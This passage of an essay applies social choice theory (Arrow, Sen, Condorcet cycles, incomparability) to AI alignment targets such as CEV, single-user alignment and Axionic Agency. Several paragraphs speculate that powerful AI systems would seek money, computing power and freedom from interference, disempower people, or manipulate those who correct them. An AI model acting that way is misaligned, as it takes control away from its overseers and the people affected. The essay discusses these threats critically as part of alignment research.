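Eckersley recommends letting the ranking have gaps, so that an AI can treat two options as incomparable. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, quotes an example from Parfit that shows how a gap differs from a tie. Being a writer might not be better than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be better than being a slightly less successful writer. If the first two careers were exactly tied, being a doctor would have to be better than being the less successful writer. If the first two are incomparable, neither the doctor's career nor the less successful writer's has to be better than the other.

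Breaking a cycle takes at least two gaps. Suppose the only gap is between A and D. Then D is better than C, C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A. By transitivity, D is better than A, so there is no gap between them. The same reasoning works for any other pair in the cycle.

Two gaps are enough to break this cycle, but the result depends on where they are.

| Gaps in the cycle | Remaining ranking | Condition not fully met |
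|---|---|---|
| A and D, A and B | D is better than C, which is at least as good as B; A is incomparable with all three | Quality |
| A and B, B and C | A is at least as good as D, which is better than C; B is incomparable with all three | Inequality aversion |

(Dominance addition holds in both cases, because it requires only that B isn't worse than A. Eckersley's statement that at least two conditions become uncertain assumes that it requires B to be at least as good as A.)

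With gaps in the first pair of places, the AI no longer ranks D above A, but it may still choose D. A gap is a milder failure than a reversal, but someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant would probably prefer the other arrangement. Developers therefore still have to decide which condition to weaken, which is close to the choice Eckersley wanted to avoid.

Another route to the Repugnant Conclusion is a long series of populations, each larger and slightly worse off than the one before. Parfit hoped to block this route with gaps. If each step leads to a gap instead of an improvement, the first population can still be better than the last. Arrhenius thinks this might work if each step loses some of the best things in life. But he asks why the last population couldn't contain just as many of them and a lot more suffering.

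Eckersley also considers an AI that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking gets at least one comparison in a cycle wrong. If the cycle has n comparisons, their chances of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/n or more. For the four populations, that is 25%.

With three options, Eckersley's minimum is a form of Condorcet's cycle. Suppose an AI considers the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally likely to be correct. It then gives A a two-thirds chance of being better than B, B the same chance of being better than C, and C the same chance of being better than A. If it always switched to the option more likely to be better, it would go from C to B to A and back to C. Eckersley suggests choosing at random among options that are likely enough to be best, or asking a supervisor unless one option is clearly ahead. The problem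 also remains when the AI is uncertain about what will happen, since *Population Ethics under Risk* derives similar impossibility results for gambles between populations.

### Acting on a ranking with gaps

Gaps in an AI's ranking needn't stop it from choosing. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, points out that if the ranking is transitive, a finite set of options always contains at least one that no other option beats. If several options are unbeaten, as with A and D when they are incomparable, the AI needs some way to choose among them. Eckersley lists several possibilities and calls none of them ideal.

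Choosing at random would produce D half the time. Doing nothing is also a choice, and in a hospital it may be the worst one. Treating incomparable options as equally good would bring back the problem with the two writing careers. Asking a person keeps people in control, but that person then decides every case the ranking leaves open, so developers have to choose them carefully.

Arrow's problem also returns if the AI builds its ranking from people's rankings. Weymark proved that if the group's ranking is transitive but may have gaps, Arrow's other conditions still produce an oligarchy, as in Gibbard's theorem. Unlike in Gibbard's theorem, when two oligarchs disagree about a pair of options, the group leaves the pair unranked instead of declaring a tie.

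If the rule must also treat everyone equally and satisfy a slightly stronger version of Pareto, only one rule is left. It ranks one option at least as high as another only when everybody does. In a population of a million, one dissenter is enough to create a gap between two options. Calling it a gap instead of a tie makes little difference to what the AI does, because both kinds of oligarchy leave the same options unbeaten if no individual's ranking contains ties. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* shows that Arrow's result can also hold when individuals' own rankings have gaps.

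These results are about rules that use only rankings. An AI that can roughly compare different people's utilities can do better. Suppose it knows only that a unit of Alice's utility counts for between half and twice as much as a unit of Bob's. It could rank one option above another when the weighted sum of their utilities is higher for every ratio in that range.

| Change | Value at the lowest ratio | Value at the highest ratio | Verdict |
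|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gains 10, Bob loses 3 | +2 | +17 | Better |
| Alice gains 4, Bob loses 3 | −1 | +5 | Incomparable |
| Alice gains 1, Bob loses 3 | −2.5 | −1 | Worse |

This ranking satisfies the Pareto principle and keeps every part of expected utility theory except completeness. It uses many of Harsanyi's weighted sums at once and leaves two options unranked when the sums order them differently. A coherent AI can therefore have a set of objective functions, rather than exactly one or none. How often it is unable to rank its options depends on how wide the range of weights is, and narrowing that range takes better information about people or more agreement about how to compare them.

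### Can someone exploit the gaps?

A defender of completeness can argue that gaps in an AI's preferences leave it open to exploitation. Suppose an AI travel agent has booked a seaside hotel with breakfast, and it considers a mountain cabin incomparable with the hotel, with or without breakfast. If someone offers to swap the hotel booking for the cabin, and then the cabin for the hotel without breakfast, the AI's preferences allow it to accept both trades. It would then have a worse booking than it started with. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

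But the AI's preferences permit these swaps without requiring them. It could refuse any swap that isn't a definite improvement and so never end up worse off, but it might then stick with whatever it happened to have first. Alternatively, it could remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse, so that it accepts the cabin but not the hotel without breakfast. Its choices would then depend on its history, which some people consider irrational, but nobody could use this series of swaps against it. An AI with a strict cycle is in a worse position because it prefers what it gets in every trade to what it gives up.

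Grace (2021) gives an example of waste caused by inconsistent preferences in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes it can't attend. Grace argues that such waste gives an AI, or the people who build it, a reason to make its preferences more consistent.

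Grace was replying to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some objective function. The assistant might, for instance, value exactly that sequence of purchases. Grace answers that coherence depends on what the assistant really prefers, not only on whether an observer can rationalise its behaviour. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans have remained inconsistent for a very long time.

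Grace argues that an AI has a reason to fill gaps in its preferences because they lead to waste. An AI that follows a rule preventing those gaps from causing losses doesn't have this reason. Its developers might still want to fill them if, for example, the AI kept stopping to ask for help.

Shah's point also limits what Eckersley can claim. An AI that asks for help whenever it is torn between options behaves as if it were maximising a function that scores asking highly in those cases. No behaviour would prove that an AI lacked an objective function, so Eckersley's recommendation has to be about how an AI compares options internally.

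Eckersley hopes that uncertainty will also make AI systems safer. He conjectures that powerful systems with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives won't unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and there is a reason to doubt the second. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for most goals. If every ranking an AI considers possible favours having more of them, the AI can prefer more to less despite its uncertainty. Uncertainty would then protect people only to the extent that some of those rankings put enough value on leaving people in control.

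## Does aligning with one person, or with no one's values, avoid the theorems?

Developers who write an objective function for many people have to decide how much each person counts. They could avoid that question by aligning an AI with one person, or by defining alignment without reference to anyone's values. Much of the appeal of these two approaches comes from the problems that seem to arise when a very powerful AI serves a group.

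### What humanity would want

The best-known group target for such an AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and then do what humanity as a whole would want. Extrapolation could remove disagreements that come from ignorance, as when two people disagree about a vaccine only because one is wrong about its side effects. Other disagreements may remain, so CEV still needs a rule for combining people's extrapolated preferences.

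In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg examines several such rules, assuming that the AI already knows exactly what everyone wants. One rule picks any option that would beat every other in a majority vote. If 51% of people agreed about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, an AI following this rule would hurt the 49% as much as it could. A bare majority in a democracy has reason to hold back, because persecuting half a country could start a civil war, but a powerful enough AI could do it without risk.

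Another rule rescales everyone's utilities to have a variance of 1 across the options and adds them up. Cederborg's Bob gives one option the maximum score and every other option the minimum. Suppose everyone else finds half the options good and half bad. After rescaling, the gap between good and bad is 2 for each of them, but Bob's gap is about the square root of the number of options. With 10,000 options his gap is 100, so he counts for as much as 50 other people. With 10²¹ options, which isn't many for an AI choosing between possible futures, he could outvote about 16 billion people.

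The most recent version of CEV uses a parliament. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if a random draw will decide whose vote counts, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. Cederborg points out that this rewards cruelty. Suppose there are 1,000 delegates, and Bill sincerely believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If his preferred outcome would reduce each other person's utility by a million units, his one-in-a-thousand chance gives each of them an expected loss of 1,000 units, and they should be willing to give up nearly that much to make him vote for something else. If it would reduce their utility by only 1,000 units each, they would give up at most one unit each. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, some voters accept a negotiated outcome because nothing else removes the risk that the AI will target them personally.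 Yudkowsky added a description of the problem to his own page on CEV in 2023.

The parliament could consider only actions that make nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. Cederborg replies that with billions of people there are no such actions. Two people can be enough to rule them all out, if one thinks an AI that spares heretics is worse than no AI and the other is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. A defender of CEV could hope that the first person's view wouldn't survive extrapolation, but this would have to be true of everyone with a similar view.

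### One flaw or several?

Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause, which is that the AI does not give each person meaningful influence over which preferences it adopts about that person. An AI that does give people this influence has the "Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence" (SPADI) feature. Cederborg argues that no alignment target is safe without SPADI, and that no "Group AI", meaning any AI that does what a group wants, can have it.

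The proof uses the example of Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him. They disagree about nothing else, all feel equally strongly, attach no value to autonomy, and agree that the will of the group is to stop the knuckle-cracking. A Group AI would change Dave and an AI with SPADI would leave him alone, so no Group AI can have SPADI.

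The argument depends heavily on the assumption that everyone agrees about the will of the group. An AI following Sen's unanimity rule, for example, would leave Dave alone, because he objects to being changed. Cederborg could answer that such a rule doesn't express what the group wants. But then "Group AI" excludes targets that combine people's views while protecting each person's say over their own life, so the argument doesn't rule out a large family of targets, rather than just one. Cederborg would probably welcome this, since the aim is to protect individuals.

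Sen's liberal paradox applies to targets in that family if at least two people can each settle some question about themselves, and the AI may then have to override a preference that everyone shares. Many preferences also concern several people at once. If Dave's mother wants him to marry Carol, it is unclear whose influence should prevail. These difficulties seem much less dangerous than a hostile majority with an all-powerful AI.

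### Measuring votes in the brain

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, suggested that CEV could avoid Arrow's theorem. He argued that the brain encodes how strongly people prefer things, and that these strengths have a natural unit, how many times neurons fire per second. An AI that could read these strengths wouldn't be limited to rankings.

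Several readers were unconvinced. Kaj Sotala suspected that the neuroscience was a dangerous oversimplification. Scott Alexander worried that the signals might measure what people feel drawn to, when CEV should use what they approve of. Wei Dai thought it morally indefensible to weigh people by whatever scale their brains happen to use. If Ann's neurons fire 40 times a second for a concert and Bob's fire 20 times a second for a film, Ann's wish would count double, even if the only difference is that her neurons are faster. A commenter called roystgnr pointed out that someone who could modify their own mind might multiply all their signals by 100, so that their wishes counted a hundred times as much while their choices stayed the same.

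If firing rates are comparable between people, lukeprog is right that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. But neuroscience can't show that firing rates are the right measure of how much each person's wishes should count.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) replied that the escape fails because Kalai and Schmeidler had extended Arrow's result to strengths of preference. The post seems to misread their theorem. It treats continuity as an assumption about each person's utilities, but the theorem assumes continuity of the aggregation rule. In the comments, Qiaochu Yuan added that the theorem also assumes people's utilities have no common unit, which lukeprog had denied. Yuan also warned against taking theorems too seriously, since they often stop holding if one assumption changes slightly.

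Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if an AI simply added up everyone's utilities. The commenter gwern answered that people would have an incentive to become "utility monsters", whose enormous utilities outweigh everyone else's, just as candidates have one to stuff ballot boxes. Yudkowsky suggested an auction in which everyone has the same budget, and argued that it should violate Independence. For example, four people might each have ten tokens to spend for or against any option.

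| Person | If C is available | If C is not available |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 for A, 6 against C | 10 for A |
| Carl | 4 for A, 6 against C | 10 for A |
| Bob | 10 for B | 10 for B |
| Dee | 10 for C | Nothing |
| Total | B 10, A 8, C −2 | A 20, B 10 |

Removing C makes A win instead of B, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This seems reasonable, because Ann and Carl no longer have to spend tokens on stopping C. But the auction works by giving everyone equal influence, which is a moral choice that we can't derive from a brain scan.

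### Is one person different in kind?

Cederborg argues that extrapolating a person and extrapolating a group are completely different tasks. Even without extrapolation, a person exists, wants things, and can object to a bad account of what they want. But without a rule for combining preferences, a group is just billions of people who disagree, including about which rule to use.

In *Conflict and Social Agency*, Levi (1982) notes that writers have compared the mind to a state since Plato, and that economists with no sympathy for the idea of group minds often treat a whole family as one consumer. This comparison between a person and a group matters here because a person may have several criteria that conflict, as voters' preferences do.

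*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) used this idea to explain why one person's preferences might form a cycle. May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, described as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

This is Condorcet's profile with criteria in place of voters. Each student saw the partners two at a time, on different occasions, and had to pick one. Seventeen students, or 27%, preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, each time choosing the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. If the students had chosen at random, about eight would have produced this cycle.

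A cycle in someone's choices doesn't always show that their preferences are cyclic. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose published an experiment in which 74 students judged which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13. He found 341 cycles, but over 90% didn't recur when the same students repeated the task two months later. He blamed carelessness and near-ties. May's students couldn't express indifference either, and never saw all three partners together.

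Some choices seem to produce cycles more reliably. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to encourage cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. Their designs drew on a mathematical paradox, which we can illustrate with three lottery tickets, each equally likely to pay any of its three prizes.

| Ticket | Possible prizes | Chance of paying more than the next ticket |
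|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 | 5/9 against B |
| B | $1, $6, $8 | 5/9 against C |
| C | $3, $5, $7 | 5/9 against A |

Someone who always picks whichever of two tickets is more likely to pay more will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though all three pay $5 on average.

So one person can have a cycle, but that doesn't mean Arrow's theorem applies to them. Susan Hurley argued in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985) that it doesn't apply when the criteria are moral values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. A voter might come to prefer a cruel policy to a kind one, but the policies' ranking by kindness would stay the same. Unrestricted domain is therefore the wrong condition for a rule that weighs moral reasons.

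Morreau replied in 2014 that single-profile impossibility theorems may sometimes still apply. The earlier single-profile theorems relied on neutrality, which requires the same verdict on any two pairs that the criteria rank in the same way. Suppose one of May's students avoids the cycle by ranking the partners in the order x, y, z. She then prefers x to z even though x is better only on intelligence, so neutrality requires her to prefer the more intelligent of two partners whenever the other is both more beautiful and wealthier.

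This is a strange thing to require of anyone. The student might accept a slightly less intelligent partner who is much richer, but not a much less intelligent one who is slightly richer. She can make such judgments because she can compare the size of differences on separate criteria. This resembles an interpersonal comparison, but it is easier to justify because the criteria are hers and she has the authority to decide how much each one matters.

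Hurley's reply also has a limit, because an AI assistant makes thousands of decisions with different options. Most patterns of agreement and conflict between the criteria will eventually occur, even if no criterion ever changes its ranking. This leads to an impossibility only if the assistant must treat all decisions with the same pattern alike, which a person who cares about the size of differences wouldn't want. But if the person hasn't settled every trade-off, the assistant has to act on a ranking with gaps.

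### What one person can't settle

If an assistant's choices affect only its user, it has no other people's preferences to combine, so it avoids voting cycles and strategic voting. This advantage holds even if the user's preferences aren't perfectly consistent.

But a user may give conflicting instructions at different times. On Monday, someone tells an assistant never to let them order takeaway, and on Friday they tell it to order a pizza. Following the latest instruction would defeat the purpose of Monday's. Someone also has to decide who counts as the user, for instance when a hospital's assistant receives instructions from the hospital, a doctor and a patient.

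The user's choices may also affect other people. Suppose one very powerful AI makes decisions for everyone by following Tim's preferences. If Tim's preferences form a consistent ranking, this satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, and Tim would probably be a dictator in the ordinary sense too. Cederborg's objection to group targets is even stronger here, because people other than Tim have no influence over the AI's goals for them.

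Giving everyone their own assistant is much more attractive. Laws, markets and courts already deal with many conflicts between people without needing a collective ranking of everything. If two people's assistants both try to buy the same house, the seller can accept the higher bid. This is probably the best argument for aligning AI systems with individual users. It depends on the assistants being unable to overpower or evade those institutions, and on people having fairly equal access to them.

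Individual assistants may also only postpone the question of a group target. Cederborg made this point to a reader who expected developers to choose instruction-following, noting that people could later use such an AI to build one that serves humanity as a whole. They couldn't ask it for the correct way to combine everyone's wishes, because that isn't a technical problem with one solution. They would first have to give it a way to resolve disagreements.

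### Alignment without anyone's values

An independent project called Axionic Agency defines alignment without reference to one person's values or a group's. *What the Field Calls “Alignment” Once Goals Collapse* (McFadzean, 2025), which lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, argues that an AI able to reflect on itself can't keep a fixed goal. As it learns, it will revise the concepts it uses to understand the goal, and no original meaning is privileged. On this view, alignment can't be defined as the AI continuing to want X, and only the structure of the AI's interpretation can remain constant.

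In the formal version, an AI has a network of constraints, C, a set of possibilities it can represent, Ω, and a region S within Ω where the constraints are satisfied. When the AI refines its picture of the world, it stays aligned if the change preserves interpretation and meets two further conditions, called RSI and ATI. RSI requires the symmetries of the constraints to carry over. ATI requires the satisfied region to stay the same, except that the AI now describes it in more detail. The states connected by such changes form a single class, the "Alignment Target Object", and an AI is aligned as long as it stays within that class.

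Suppose an AI has to keep a nursery warm, and at first it can distinguish only warm rooms from cold ones. Later it learns to tell warm, dry rooms from warm, damp ones. ATI requires both kinds of warm room to count as success. It also stops the AI from counting some cold rooms as "warm" to make its job easier. This is sensible, because an AI that redefines its goals whenever they become inconvenient would be useless and possibly dangerous.

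However, an AI that keeps the nursery cold would be just as well aligned under this definition, as long as it also preserved its interpretation. McFadzean accepts that the definition is content-free and doesn't guarantee benevolence, safety or human survival. The definition is about how an AI should keep its aims as it learns, so developers still have to choose those aims. The candidates again include one user's instructions, a group's preferences and a set of principles.

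McFadzean argues that the definition isn't empty, because most agents would violate it when they reflect on themselves. But a condition can exclude almost everything and still give little guidance, just as a rule against changing your destination doesn't help you choose one.

Requiring the satisfied region to stay exactly the same also creates a problem. Once the AI can detect damp, the baby's parents would probably want it to treat a damp nursery as a failure. If it did, it would leave its original class and count as misaligned, even though it would be serving the parents better. The definition doesn't distinguish this small improvement from a complete reversal of the AI's purpose. Relaxing the requirement would mean deciding which changes in interpretation are acceptable. If that decision depends on several criteria, Arrow's theorem may become relevant again. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi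 has argued that the theorem limits theories on which the correct interpretation of language is the one that best satisfies several criteria overall.

The argument for the surviving target is that every rival collapses under reflection, lets the AI satisfy its goals by reinterpreting them, or relies on a privileged anchor for meaning. This doesn't rule out an AI whose developers or users keep correcting its interpretation. Such an AI relies on an anchor, the people who can tell it what they meant. That may be risky, because people make mistakes and a powerful AI might manipulate them, but it isn't incoherent. McFadzean excludes corrigibility as a definition of alignment on the grounds that it is part of the content of an AI's interpretation and doesn't stay constant through every change. This exclusion follows from defining alignment as whatever stays constant.

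The project also cites Arrow's theorem as an argument against combining human values, but the theorem doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Elsewhere, the project recommends corrigible agents with limited powers that keep one another in check. Developers could try to build these, but they would first have to decide who may correct the agents and what limits to set.
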